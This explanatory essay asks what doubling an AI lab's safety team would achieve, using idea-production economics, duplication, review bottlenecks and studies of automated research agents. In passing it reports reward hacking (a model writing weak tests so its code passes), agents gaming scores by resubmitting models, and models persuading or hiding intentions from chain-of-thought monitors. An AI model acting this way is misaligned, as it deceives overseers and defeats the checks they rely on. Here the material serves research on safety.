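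If David Robinson is right that nobody yet knows how to align much more capable models, refining today's methods won't be enough, and a lab will also need the rare people who can start new research agendas. Jason Owen-Smith, who helped create the disruption index, told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small ones to attempt risky projects. A lab could follow that advice by putting big, fairly hierarchical teams on release work and small, flat ones on problems nobody knows how to solve.

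The lab would have trouble checking whether this worked. Researchers who use the index usually wait at least five years for citations to accumulate, so a safety paper from 2026 won't have a dependable score until 2031. Confidential safeguards receive no citations. A quicker test would be to ask outside experts who don't know which team did the work whether each project started something new or improved something old.

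## Do good safety problems run out?

A lab that doubles its safety team needs about twice as many projects worth doing. People who doubt that those projects exist may mean that the easiest results in a research area are gone, that researchers are repeating one another's work, or that the field has too few problems ready to work on. A lab can move to a new area when the easy results run out, and it can reduce repetition by telling researchers what their colleagues are doing. A shortage of problems ready to work on is harder to fix because someone has to think of them.

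### How economists model the supply of ideas

Economists who study long-run growth use a formula for how quickly researchers produce ideas:

new ideas = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and λ is the same returns exponent as in the formula for a team's output. A is the stock of ideas already found. In the team formula, A covered everything except headcount, but here θ × A^φ does. θ (theta) is a constant that covers things like tools, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones.

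λ can be below 1 here because two researchers working at the same time may make the same discovery. φ is about what happens over time. If it is above zero, old ideas help people find new ones, as the microscope helped biologists. If it is below zero, people have taken the easy ideas and left the hard ones. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave 80,000 Hours an example that he credited to the blogger Scott Alexander. Someone could discover phosphorus by examining their own urine, but discovering element 110 meant shipping samples to the one laboratory in the world that could study them.

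Economists usually measure progress in percentages, so they count ideas as getting harder to find whenever φ is below 1. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.1. Ten researchers with a stock of 100 ideas find 10 more in a year, which is growth of 10%. Once the stock reaches 400, the same ten people find 20 a year, but growth falls to 5%. Each researcher is now twice as productive, but the lab needs 20 of them to get back to 10%.

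The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort had risen a lot while growth per researcher had fallen sharply. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is an increase of 6.6% a year over about 45 years, so the number of researchers had to double roughly every 11 years to keep progress steady.

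If density doubled every two years, it rose several million-fold over the same period. A chip researcher today therefore adds far more components than one did in the 1970s, but far fewer doublings. If λ is 1, these figures imply that φ is about 0.8, so earlier ideas helped a great deal, but not enough to keep doublings per researcher constant.

The blog Nintil describes the method as taking steady progress as given and working out how much research effort it requires. It also mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States. Nobody could do the same for AI safety, because safety has no equivalent of chip density to measure. It also isn't clear which definition of "harder" applies. If a safety team has a fixed list of safeguards to build, its progress is the number it finishes each year. If it has to keep pace with models that improve exponentially,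 then like the chip designers it may need more people every year.

### Repeating other people's work

Suppose a field has a number of equally good problems, and each researcher independently picks one at random. The table shows how many different problems they cover on average.

| Researchers | Covered, out of 20 problems | Covered, out of 200 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 19.1 |
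| 40 | 17.4 | 36.3 |

With only 20 problems, going from 20 researchers to 40 raises the number covered by about a third, a λ of 0.44. With 200 problems, the same growth gives a λ of 0.93. So duplication is much worse when good problems are few, and a field could raise its λ by finding more.

Inside one lab, a manager can prevent nearly all duplicated work by asking people what they are working on. The bigger danger is that several labs do the same thing. Google DeepMind's safety team thinks its focus on future systems mostly avoids this. It also believes it is more inclined than the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI to settle factual disputes rather than produce striking demonstrations. For example, it studied when training on a model's written reasoning is risky, where others might have built examples of such training going wrong. This is the team's own perception of its rivals, though, and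 it can't see their unpublished work.

Labs also have reasons to keep results to themselves for a while. Shah told 80,000 Hours that an evaluation can be good enough for Google DeepMind to base decisions on well before it is good enough to publish. Meanwhile, another lab may build much the same test. Details of tests that check whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons can be dangerous to share at all, so some repetition there is probably worth accepting.

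Even published results go unnoticed. Shah said research tends to spread by word of mouth, and that his team, which has mostly been in London, is less connected to that network than people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Policy researchers have told him they found the evaluation details in Google DeepMind's safety reports useful, but when he asks whether they read the fuller paper on the same evaluation, they usually haven't heard of it. Someone who doesn't know a result exists may well spend six months producing it again.

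Some duplication is useful. Shah complained that academics often compare their new method with a standard one they haven't set up properly, which makes the new method look better than it is. A second team that repeated the comparison more carefully would help the field, even though its work wouldn't add to a count of new ideas.

Duplication is also less wasteful when a problem is very hard. If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one works, and ten more add only 10 percentage points. If each attempt has a 1% chance, ten give 9.6% and twenty give 18.2%, nearly double. So if David Robinson is right that nobody knows how to align much more capable models, a lab shouldn't worry much that several groups are trying at once. This holds only if the attempts are independent, because groups that share a mistaken assumption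 will all fail.

### One research area that is getting harder

Google DeepMind's team thinks it has already made many of the easier gains in monitoring models' chain of thought. Most of the team's control research had so far gone into this one area, according to Farquhar and Shah (2026) in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*.

Many of the first questions about monitoring models' written reasoning took little work to answer, such as how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches bad behaviour, and whether the model can persuade the monitor not to raise an alarm. The reasoning gave researchers a new and readable source of evidence about what models were doing. Shah explained to 80,000 Hours that today's language models can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in sequence before they have to write something down. On a hard task, the written text therefore works as the model's memory, and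 some of its reasoning has to appear there. That reasoning is in a language people can read because models first learn from human writing.

In the interview, which host Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah guessed that monitoring models' written reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years. After that, he thinks models may reason in ways that people can't follow. His team's work on such models could include new ways to investigate why a model did something, interpretability methods for models that don't reason in words, and more realistic attempts to break the team's own safeguards.

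The team's remark about easier gains is brief and not backed by measurements. But a team trying to attract recruits has little reason to exaggerate how much of its work is already done, so the remark is probably sincere. It is good evidence that results in a single area get harder to find within a few years. The team responded by moving its effort elsewhere and was still asking for more people, so the remark is only weak evidence that the same is true of the whole field.

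People who know one area well have to learn another when they move. But a lab that put every new hire in the area where it had the most expertise would see its returns fall sooner than one that opened new areas as it grew.

### New models, new problems

The best reason to think that safety problems won't run out is that the models safety researchers study keep changing, and each new one can do things the last one could not. Farquhar and Shah say that two of the team's newer areas, deep alignment and stress testing, exist because models became more capable.

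Jailbreaks are a clear example of a known problem that became worth a lab's time only when models improved. Researchers had studied them for years, and some took the ease of jailbreaking as proof that companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop them, because models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. Once models became strong enough to help someone do real harm, the company started working on defences, and he said it would now use good outside research on them.

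Other problems appear when developers change how they train models. One of the team's papers deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model that has to write both a program and its tests might write easy tests and then a program that passes only those. The team's method scores each step separately, so a high score for the program never rewards the model for writing weak tests. The method works even if nobody could have spotted the trick. But Shah pointed out that it matters only when developers train models on long tasks with many steps, which had begun in earnest only that year. The idea behind the method was old, and he described the team's contribution as showing that it works on existing language models.

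Better models can also overturn answers that researchers thought they had. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to training data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. By 2025 opinion had moved towards removing it, because such text might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or help a misaligned model anticipate safeguards.

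The idea-production formula leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that the stock of ideas never shrinks. Suppose a safety team relies on 40 working results, and each new generation of models makes a quarter of them useless. The team has to find 10 new results per generation to keep its total at 40, so if it finds 15, it gains 5. If the team doubles in size and λ is 0.7, it finds 24 and gains 14, nearly three times as much, despite diminishing returns to headcount. When results expire, a small team can spend most of its effort replacing them.

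Nearly all of these examples come from one research leader at one company, and he was looking back at problems that turned out to matter. Nobody has counted how many new safety problems each generation of models brings, or compared that count with the number that researchers can solve.

### Could a new hire start on it?

An open question becomes a project that a new hire can start once somebody has decided which experiment to run, what result would count for or against the idea, and which models and how much computing power the experiment needs.

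The lab safety teams that yams and colleagues asked about in 2024 had a backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. A capable new researcher can help with the experiments almost immediately. The questions need someone more experienced, and yams and colleagues thought experienced Iterators could work through those too.

AI safety seems very unlikely to have run out of questions. In 2025 Anthropic recommended research directions, Open Philanthropy called for proposals on technical safety, and a group of researchers reviewed the open problems in interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also invites applications for research funding.

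A long list of safety problems may still contain few projects that are ready to start. An invented example of an entry is "find out whether models hide their intentions from monitors". A new hire would have to choose a model, find a way to make it hide something, decide what counts as hiding and pick an existing method to compare against. Each choice can ruin the study, and a beginner is likely to get at least one wrong. Outside researchers have studied the narrower question of whether a model can persuade the monitor reading its reasoning that nothing is wrong. Somebody had already made many of the choices for that study, and Shah said he found the resulting numbers informative.

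Researchers who want a lab to use their work have to know even more. Shah advised them to check that the company cares about the problem, and then to offer either a solution or a way of measuring something. A solution also has to be cheap to run, add little delay and involve few of the company's teams. He suggested asking somebody at a lab before starting. Most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to talk, but he receives too many emails to answer most of them, and he admitted that such requests now feel more like a burden to him. So even finding out whether a problem is worth starting takes experienced people's time.

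Applications to funders are hard to interpret for the same reason. Hundreds of applicants would show that many people think they have a project. A funder may reject most of them because it lacks money, the projects are weak, or several applicants proposed the same thing, and each reason implies something different about the supply of problems. The most useful figure would be the share of rejected proposals that reviewers would have funded with a bigger budget.

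Funders told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions instead of many speculative new ones. Such proposals are easier to judge, and applicants get questions that somebody has already thought through. But this preference also pushes people towards the same few problems, as in the table's column with only 20 problems, which makes duplication more likely.

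### Ideas that wait their turn

For work on released models, a lab may have more good ideas than it can use. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team has a lot of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but that putting the ideas into practice is harder.

A company like Google builds one main model that must follow instructions, behave safely, answer quickly, speak several languages and more. Shah guessed that there are around a hundred such requirements. A change that makes the model safer can make it worse at something unrelated, and nobody can predict what. The company has to test every change against the other requirements, so it can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

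Suppose 30 good ideas are waiting and 5 get into each release. Ten more researchers with new ideas would make the queue longer. Ten more engineers skilled at finding and fixing side effects might get 7 ideas into each release instead of 5. Shah said that, compared with one or two years earlier, his team had more need for people who want to do the obvious thing and get it working, and less for people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

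Some ideas can avoid most of the wait to get changes into a lab's model. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs don't alter the model, so engineers can update them quickly. Monitors and new evaluations are also fairly easy to add. A lab that can't get more changes into its model could still gain from people who build these tools. Shah would find an outsider's training data persuasive if it clearly improved one measure and did no harm to a few others it might plausibly have affected.

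Economics has a similar dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. A reply in the magazine Asterisk argued that they might just be harder to sell. If so, a country could keep having good ideas while its productivity stalled, because too few of them reached customers. Likewise, if a safety team's results go unused, hiring more people would add very few safeguards to released models, and finding more research problems would not change that.

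### Who defines the new problems?

Safety research questions seem unlikely to run out while models keep improving. Shah is sure that nobody has identified all the problems that much more capable AI will bring, and his team doesn't try to. It usually plans between three months and five years ahead and deals with later problems as they come up.

He gave an odd example of a problem that nobody needs to solve yet. In anthropics, a branch of philosophy about reasoning from one's own existence, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence may rightly reach different conclusions because they are different observers. A perfectly aligned AI might therefore disagree with people on some questions. People would then have to decide whether to hand it research on those questions, but a new hire can't do much about that today.

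However, somebody has to notice when such a problem becomes urgent and describe it well enough for others to work on. This is the skill that yams and colleagues found hardest to hire for. When one of their interviewees was asked whether another person with big ideas would be useful, they replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people offered ideas that weren't. People seem to develop this skill partly by arguing for a long time with experts, who are short of time. So a lab could run out of projects even if it still had plenty of open questions.

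The earlier supervision model shows how much this could matter. In it, a senior researcher has 480 hours for mentoring over a 48-week year, enough for 2.5 juniors at 192 hours each. Suppose each junior also completes two projects a year, and the senior needs three full weeks to turn a question into a project. That adds 240 hours per junior. If all of this time must come out of the same 480 hours, the senior can support 1.1 juniors. If a good published list of problems cuts the three weeks to one, the senior can support about 1.8.

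The three-week figure is invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that juniors never think of their own projects. A finished experiment usually suggests another, and the person who ran it is often best placed to design the next one. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators get better at this by running many experiments and talking to others in the field, though some learn quickly and some never lead a team. A junior might need a senior to define the first project, help with the second and only comment on the third.

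A lab can find out whether it is short of people or projects by counting, every few months, the projects that are ready but unstaffed and the people waiting for a project. If projects are waiting, it should hire. If people are waiting, more hires will make things worse until a senior researcher has had time to write some projects down.

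## Do research agents loosen the limits or tighten them?

A lab with more projects than people could give some to research agents. Agents can already write code, run experiments and draft papers, which is much of what a junior researcher does. A safety team can do a lot more without hiring if its senior researchers can rely on the results after a quick look. If they have to check everything carefully, agents will use up their attention even faster than juniors do.

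### Agents on ten known failures

Agents do very well at safety research when someone has already defined a score to measure progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

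Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes after a monitoring model had approved the code. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent posted the score and code to a forum that all five could read.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to 100% that it closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. It also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

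The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their best method also improved a benchmark they had not been told about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's blog version has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the result better.

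To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each cost about $130, excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

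Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try again after seeing their scores, but the researchers could not revise their ideas. A researcher whose idea scored zero because it missed one benchmark might have fixed it in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability checks. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it, and researchers at frontier labs might have done better than the 28 in the study.

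The averages make the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. It sees the results as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

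The agents did not need a researcher to set their direction, either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of agents had read the same survey of published methods, so they still relied on human work. People had also chosen the ten failures, checked the benchmarks and written the rules. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, and much of the value therefore came from choosing what to measure.

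In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving existing ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision, and closed 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

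The later study came closer to production. Over about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the automated safety audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were optimising for that same audit, so the comparison probably favours them.

This kind of work has plenty of room to grow. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers". If a lab can write a good benchmark for a direction, agents can probably take over much of the search.

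### Agents on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for the conference.

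They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and this surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents made poor research decisions. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they were right. One planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

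The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures on one of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

Because both studies used the same model, the type of task probably explains much of the difference in results. Agents can replace much of the junior labour on problems with a trustworthy score. On open questions, they still need someone to judge whether an experiment is too small or an idea deserves another week, and labs are already short of people who can do that.

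### A company that doubled its code

Software companies have used agents at a larger scale than safety teams have, so they offer better evidence about what happens to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added.

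The company more than doubled its monthly pull requests per active developer in ten months, from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a smaller gain to AI, about 1.5 times. Even that estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools. The extra output seems real, since the typical pull request got larger and most of the gain didn't come from longer hours.

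Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Those percentages don't show how much the volume of code grew. As the number of agents increased, the company went from every 100 pull requests it used to handle to 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers grew. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

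Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed changes no more often than before and weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A software company can often wait for customers to find the bugs, but a safety team that wrongly believes its monitor works may find out much later, or only after something has gone wrong.

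### From drafts to finished work

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopters of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps also rose across app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

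Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A release needs code, but it also needs somebody to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish. Two numbers determine how much an increase in drafts can help if the human effort stays the same. One is s, the percentage by which finished output rises when drafts rise by 1%. The other is σ (sigma), which measures how easily drafts can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of drafts can raise finished output only to

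(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

times its old level. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, so the exponent is −1/3. If s is 0.5, the limit is 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Doubling the drafts already raises output by 21%, so almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. If s is 0.9, which means drafts are much the scarcer input, the limit is 2.15.

These figures come from software, and safety research could have a different σ. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes roles. A team that moved people from writing code to reviewing it would gain more, but a safety team whose seniors already spend most of their time on judgement has few people to move.

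### Do experienced people gain more?

Hiring managers told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI tools far better than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is poorly designed and tell the agent what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and the team has to rewrite it later.

The software studies don't show this pattern. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them, but these differences could easily be chance. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. But both studies count code, so a junior whose work a senior rewrites still looks productive. The managers were talking about quality and may well be right, but they gave impressions and had no measurements.

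He and colleagues found the largest gain, 86%, among managers. They suggest that AI lets managers who had written little code contribute again. If the same happens in safety teams, research leads who gave up experiments when they began supervising people might be able to run some again without a junior to do the coding. That would loosen the limit, as long as they didn't spend less time on their juniors as a result.

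Labs already hire with agents in mind. Google DeepMind's safety team allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. It still wants researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but says it mostly cares how productive they will be with strong agents. This may help junior candidates who have good judgement but little practice writing code by hand, though it doesn't help people who can produce a lot of code but can't tell whether it is right.

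### Senior attention sets the pace

In the earlier supervision model, a senior had 10 hours a week for 2.5 juniors. Suppose each junior produces one result a week, which the senior spends two hours checking, and the senior spends another two hours a week teaching each junior. The team finishes 2.5 results a week, and this takes all 10 of the senior's hours.

Suppose agents let each junior draft four results a week. Checking all ten drafts would take 20 hours. If the senior stops teaching and spends all 10 hours checking, the team finishes five. Output doubles while drafts quadruple. Another junior with agents would add four drafts a week but no finished results, while another senior could finish up to five more by checking the remaining drafts.

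If the lab halves its checking time to one hour, it can finish all ten results, but more of them will be wrong. The software company seems to have done roughly this.

A lab could also use AI to choose which drafts a senior researcher reads. Suppose agents produce 100 drafts, 10 of them good, and the senior has time to read 20. Picking at random, the senior would find about two good ones. An AI reviewer that passes 80% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones would leave 26, and 20 of those would include about six good ones. So even a mediocre filter could triple the number of good drafts a senior finds in the same time.

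Nobody has shown that AI reviewers are this good at judging safety research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts found, but buried them among minor complaints. The study included no good papers, so the reviewers may simply reject everything. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. Most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made were correct.

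The AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but only 14% said one had changed their view of a paper. AI reviewers look more like a useful addition to senior researchers than a replacement for them.

Seniors are also losing a quick way to screen drafts. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work. Agents can now produce polished prose whatever the quality of the research. A senior who could once reject a sloppy draft after a page may now have to look at the experiments.

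The blog post *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic, arguing that researchers will get far more done once agents do all the engineering, even if humans still supply the research taste. A lab could also let agents try many things, keep only the most interesting findings, and have agents replicate those until the lab is confident in them.

Repetition removes luck but not mistakes that every attempt shares. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A lab would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument suggests that safety teams should be slower than software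 companies to give up human review.

Deliberate shortcuts are a smaller problem so far. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any cheating the model couldn't detect in its own work.

### Coordinating people and agents

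Agents can reduce the time people spend keeping up with each other. If agents let 20 people do the work of 40, the team has 190 pairs of colleagues instead of 780. But agents also produce more code changes and more results, and people need to know what has changed and which results still hold.

Agents coordinate with one another easily. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, so reading one another's results probably helped. But agents also tend to have the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique. In the earlier Anthropic study, agents quickly converged and made much less progress unless each had a different starting point. A hundred agents therefore won't explore a hundred directions unless a person or better instructions direct them to.

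Groups of agents may need supervision of their own. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than a single agent's.

### How juniors would learn

Agents could take away much of the practice that turns juniors into good judges of research. The managers MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They want more people with research taste, which juniors have been learning through that technical work.

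Juniors may also get less feedback. He et al. note that code review passes on knowledge as well as catching faults. At the company they studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. New engineers there get far more code approved but little more advice on how to improve it. He et al. also cite work suggesting that people who rely on AI tools for long enough can lose skills they already had.

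A lab has little reason to fix this alone. Each lab already had a reason to leave training to the others, and cheap agents strengthen it. Running five agents day and night for a year would cost about $175,000 at $4 an hour, a little over half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee, though computing power for their experiments would be extra.

Agents could halve the share of juniors who become mentors by taking away practice. In the supervision model, that would cut growth in the number of mentors from 26% to 14% a year. But agents might also speed up learning, because a junior who gets an experiment's result in a day instead of a week can learn from many more experiments. If faster learning also cut training from three years to two, growth would be 22%, which nearly makes up for the lost practice. Agents that can finish a whole coding task alone became widely available only in 2025,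 so the first juniors to learn with them haven't had time to become senior.

Whether agents loosen or tighten the limits probably depends on what juniors do while the agents work. A junior who only starts an agent and passes on its report learns little about research, but one who chooses the question, predicts the result and has to explain why the prediction was wrong gets practice at the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled badly. A lab could give juniors small research questions of their own, leave most of the coding to agents, and have seniors review the juniors' choices before anyone looks at the code. These reviews also take senior time, so the lab would have to set aside hours for them before the agents' drafts fill the seniors' week.

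## What doubling a safety team would buy: a worked estimate

Scarce candidates, time spent on coordination, repeated work and a shortage of ready projects all reduce what a lab gains from doubling its safety team. An estimate can represent most of that loss with two numbers.

Take a team of 50 and add 50 people. Let q be what the average newcomer could produce once settled, as a share of what the average existing member produces. The lab then has the equivalent of 50 × (1 + q) people of the old standard. In the formula output = A × N^λ, A stays the same and cancels out, so output rises by a factor of

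(1 + q)^λ

Here q depends on whom the lab can find, and λ depends on how well a larger group can work in parallel. If both were 1, output would double.

### Three cases

The last three columns give the extra output from one newcomer as a share of the old average.

| q and λ | Output after doubling | First newcomer | Average newcomer | Last newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 1.78 times | 81% | 78% | 76% |
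| Both 0.7 | 1.45 times | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Both 0.5 | 1.22 times | 25% | 22% | 20% |

The first new hire adds λ × q times the old average contribution per member, and the last adds λ × q × (1 + q)^(λ−1) times that average. The difference is small. In the middle case, the first hire adds about half the old average and the fiftieth slightly less, so a lab that would regret the fiftieth hire should probably have doubts about the first too.

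Moderate shortfalls in both q and λ would substantially reduce the gain from doubling the team. With q at 0.7 and no other loss, output would rise by 70%. With λ at 0.7 and newcomers as good as existing staff, it would rise by 62%. With both at 0.7, it would rise by 45%.

These values are guesses, though not wild ones. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the second 50 people had a q of 0.5 or 0.72, depending on how well the lab ranked them. q could be above 1 if a lab with mostly junior staff hired a group of senior people.

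The formula relies on the generous assumption that someone half as productive causes half as much crowding. That makes sense if crowding comes from people having the same ideas, but a weak colleague attends as many meetings as a strong one and may use as much computing power. If crowding depends on headcount, output instead rises by a factor of (1 + q)/2 × 2^λ. The best case barely changes, at 1.77, and the middle case falls to 1.38. In the worst case the factor is 1.06, so doubling the payroll raises output by 6%.

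### Doubling in one year or in three

Newcomers also cost time before they settle. Suppose each works at half speed in the first year and, as in the supervision model, takes 4 hours of a senior researcher's 40-hour week. If seniors produce twice as much as the average member, each newcomer costs the team a fifth of an average member's output. (Any supervision they need after the first year counts against q.)

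If all 50 start in January, they add the work of 25 × q people that year and take away the work of 10. The team's output rises from 100 units a year to 122, 110 or 102 in the three cases. If the lab instead hires about 17 people each January for three years, output in the first year is 107, 103 or 101.

The faster plan looks better so far, but it assumes that the seniors have time to mentor everyone. If 15 seniors each give 10 hours a week, the team has 150 hours for mentoring. Fifty newcomers need 200, not counting help for the juniors already there. Suppose newcomers who have to wait for overloaded seniors work at a quarter of full speed and take up twice as much of the team's time. The table shows the middle case, with λ at 0.7 throughout.

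| Hiring plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 50 at once, seniors cope | 110 | 145 | 145 | 400 |
| 50 at once, seniors overloaded | 84 | 145 | 145 | 374 |
| 50 at once, seniors overloaded, q only 0.5 | 80 | 133 | 133 | 345 |
| About 17 a year | 103 | 119 | 134 | 356 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

Even with overloaded seniors, hiring everyone at once produces more over three years than hiring gradually, because the newcomers are there for longer. But the lab pays for 150 extra person-years instead of 100, and gets about 0.49 units from each instead of 0.56.

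Weaker hires are a bigger danger than the overload, which loses the lab 27 units once. If the lab fills 50 posts in a hurry and q drops from 0.7 to 0.5, it loses 12 units every year from then on. Being able to choose from three years of applicants instead of one may therefore be the best reason to grow slowly, ahead of protecting the seniors' time.

A lab that expects its most dangerous launch within a year should instead care mostly about the first column, where 17 hires beat 50 unless the senior staff can cope with the larger group. Rohin Shah's warning about growing by more than 25% a year fits the slower plan reasonably well, since a team growing at that rate doubles in a little over three years. But 17 hires would grow the team by a third in the first year, which is still faster than he would like.

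### What economists have measured

λ and the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find both come from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. An earlier model by Paul Romer in effect set λ to 1, so that twice as many researchers made twice as much progress. Bloom and colleagues also assumed a λ of 1 in their main estimate for the US economy, so their finding that ideas are getting harder to find provides no evidence about how much a crowd of researchers gets in its own way.

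*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of estimating the exponents. Using the same US data, it finds a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Taken literally, that estimate means doubling the country's researchers would make progress 2.5 times as fast, but the standard error is too large to rule out no effect.

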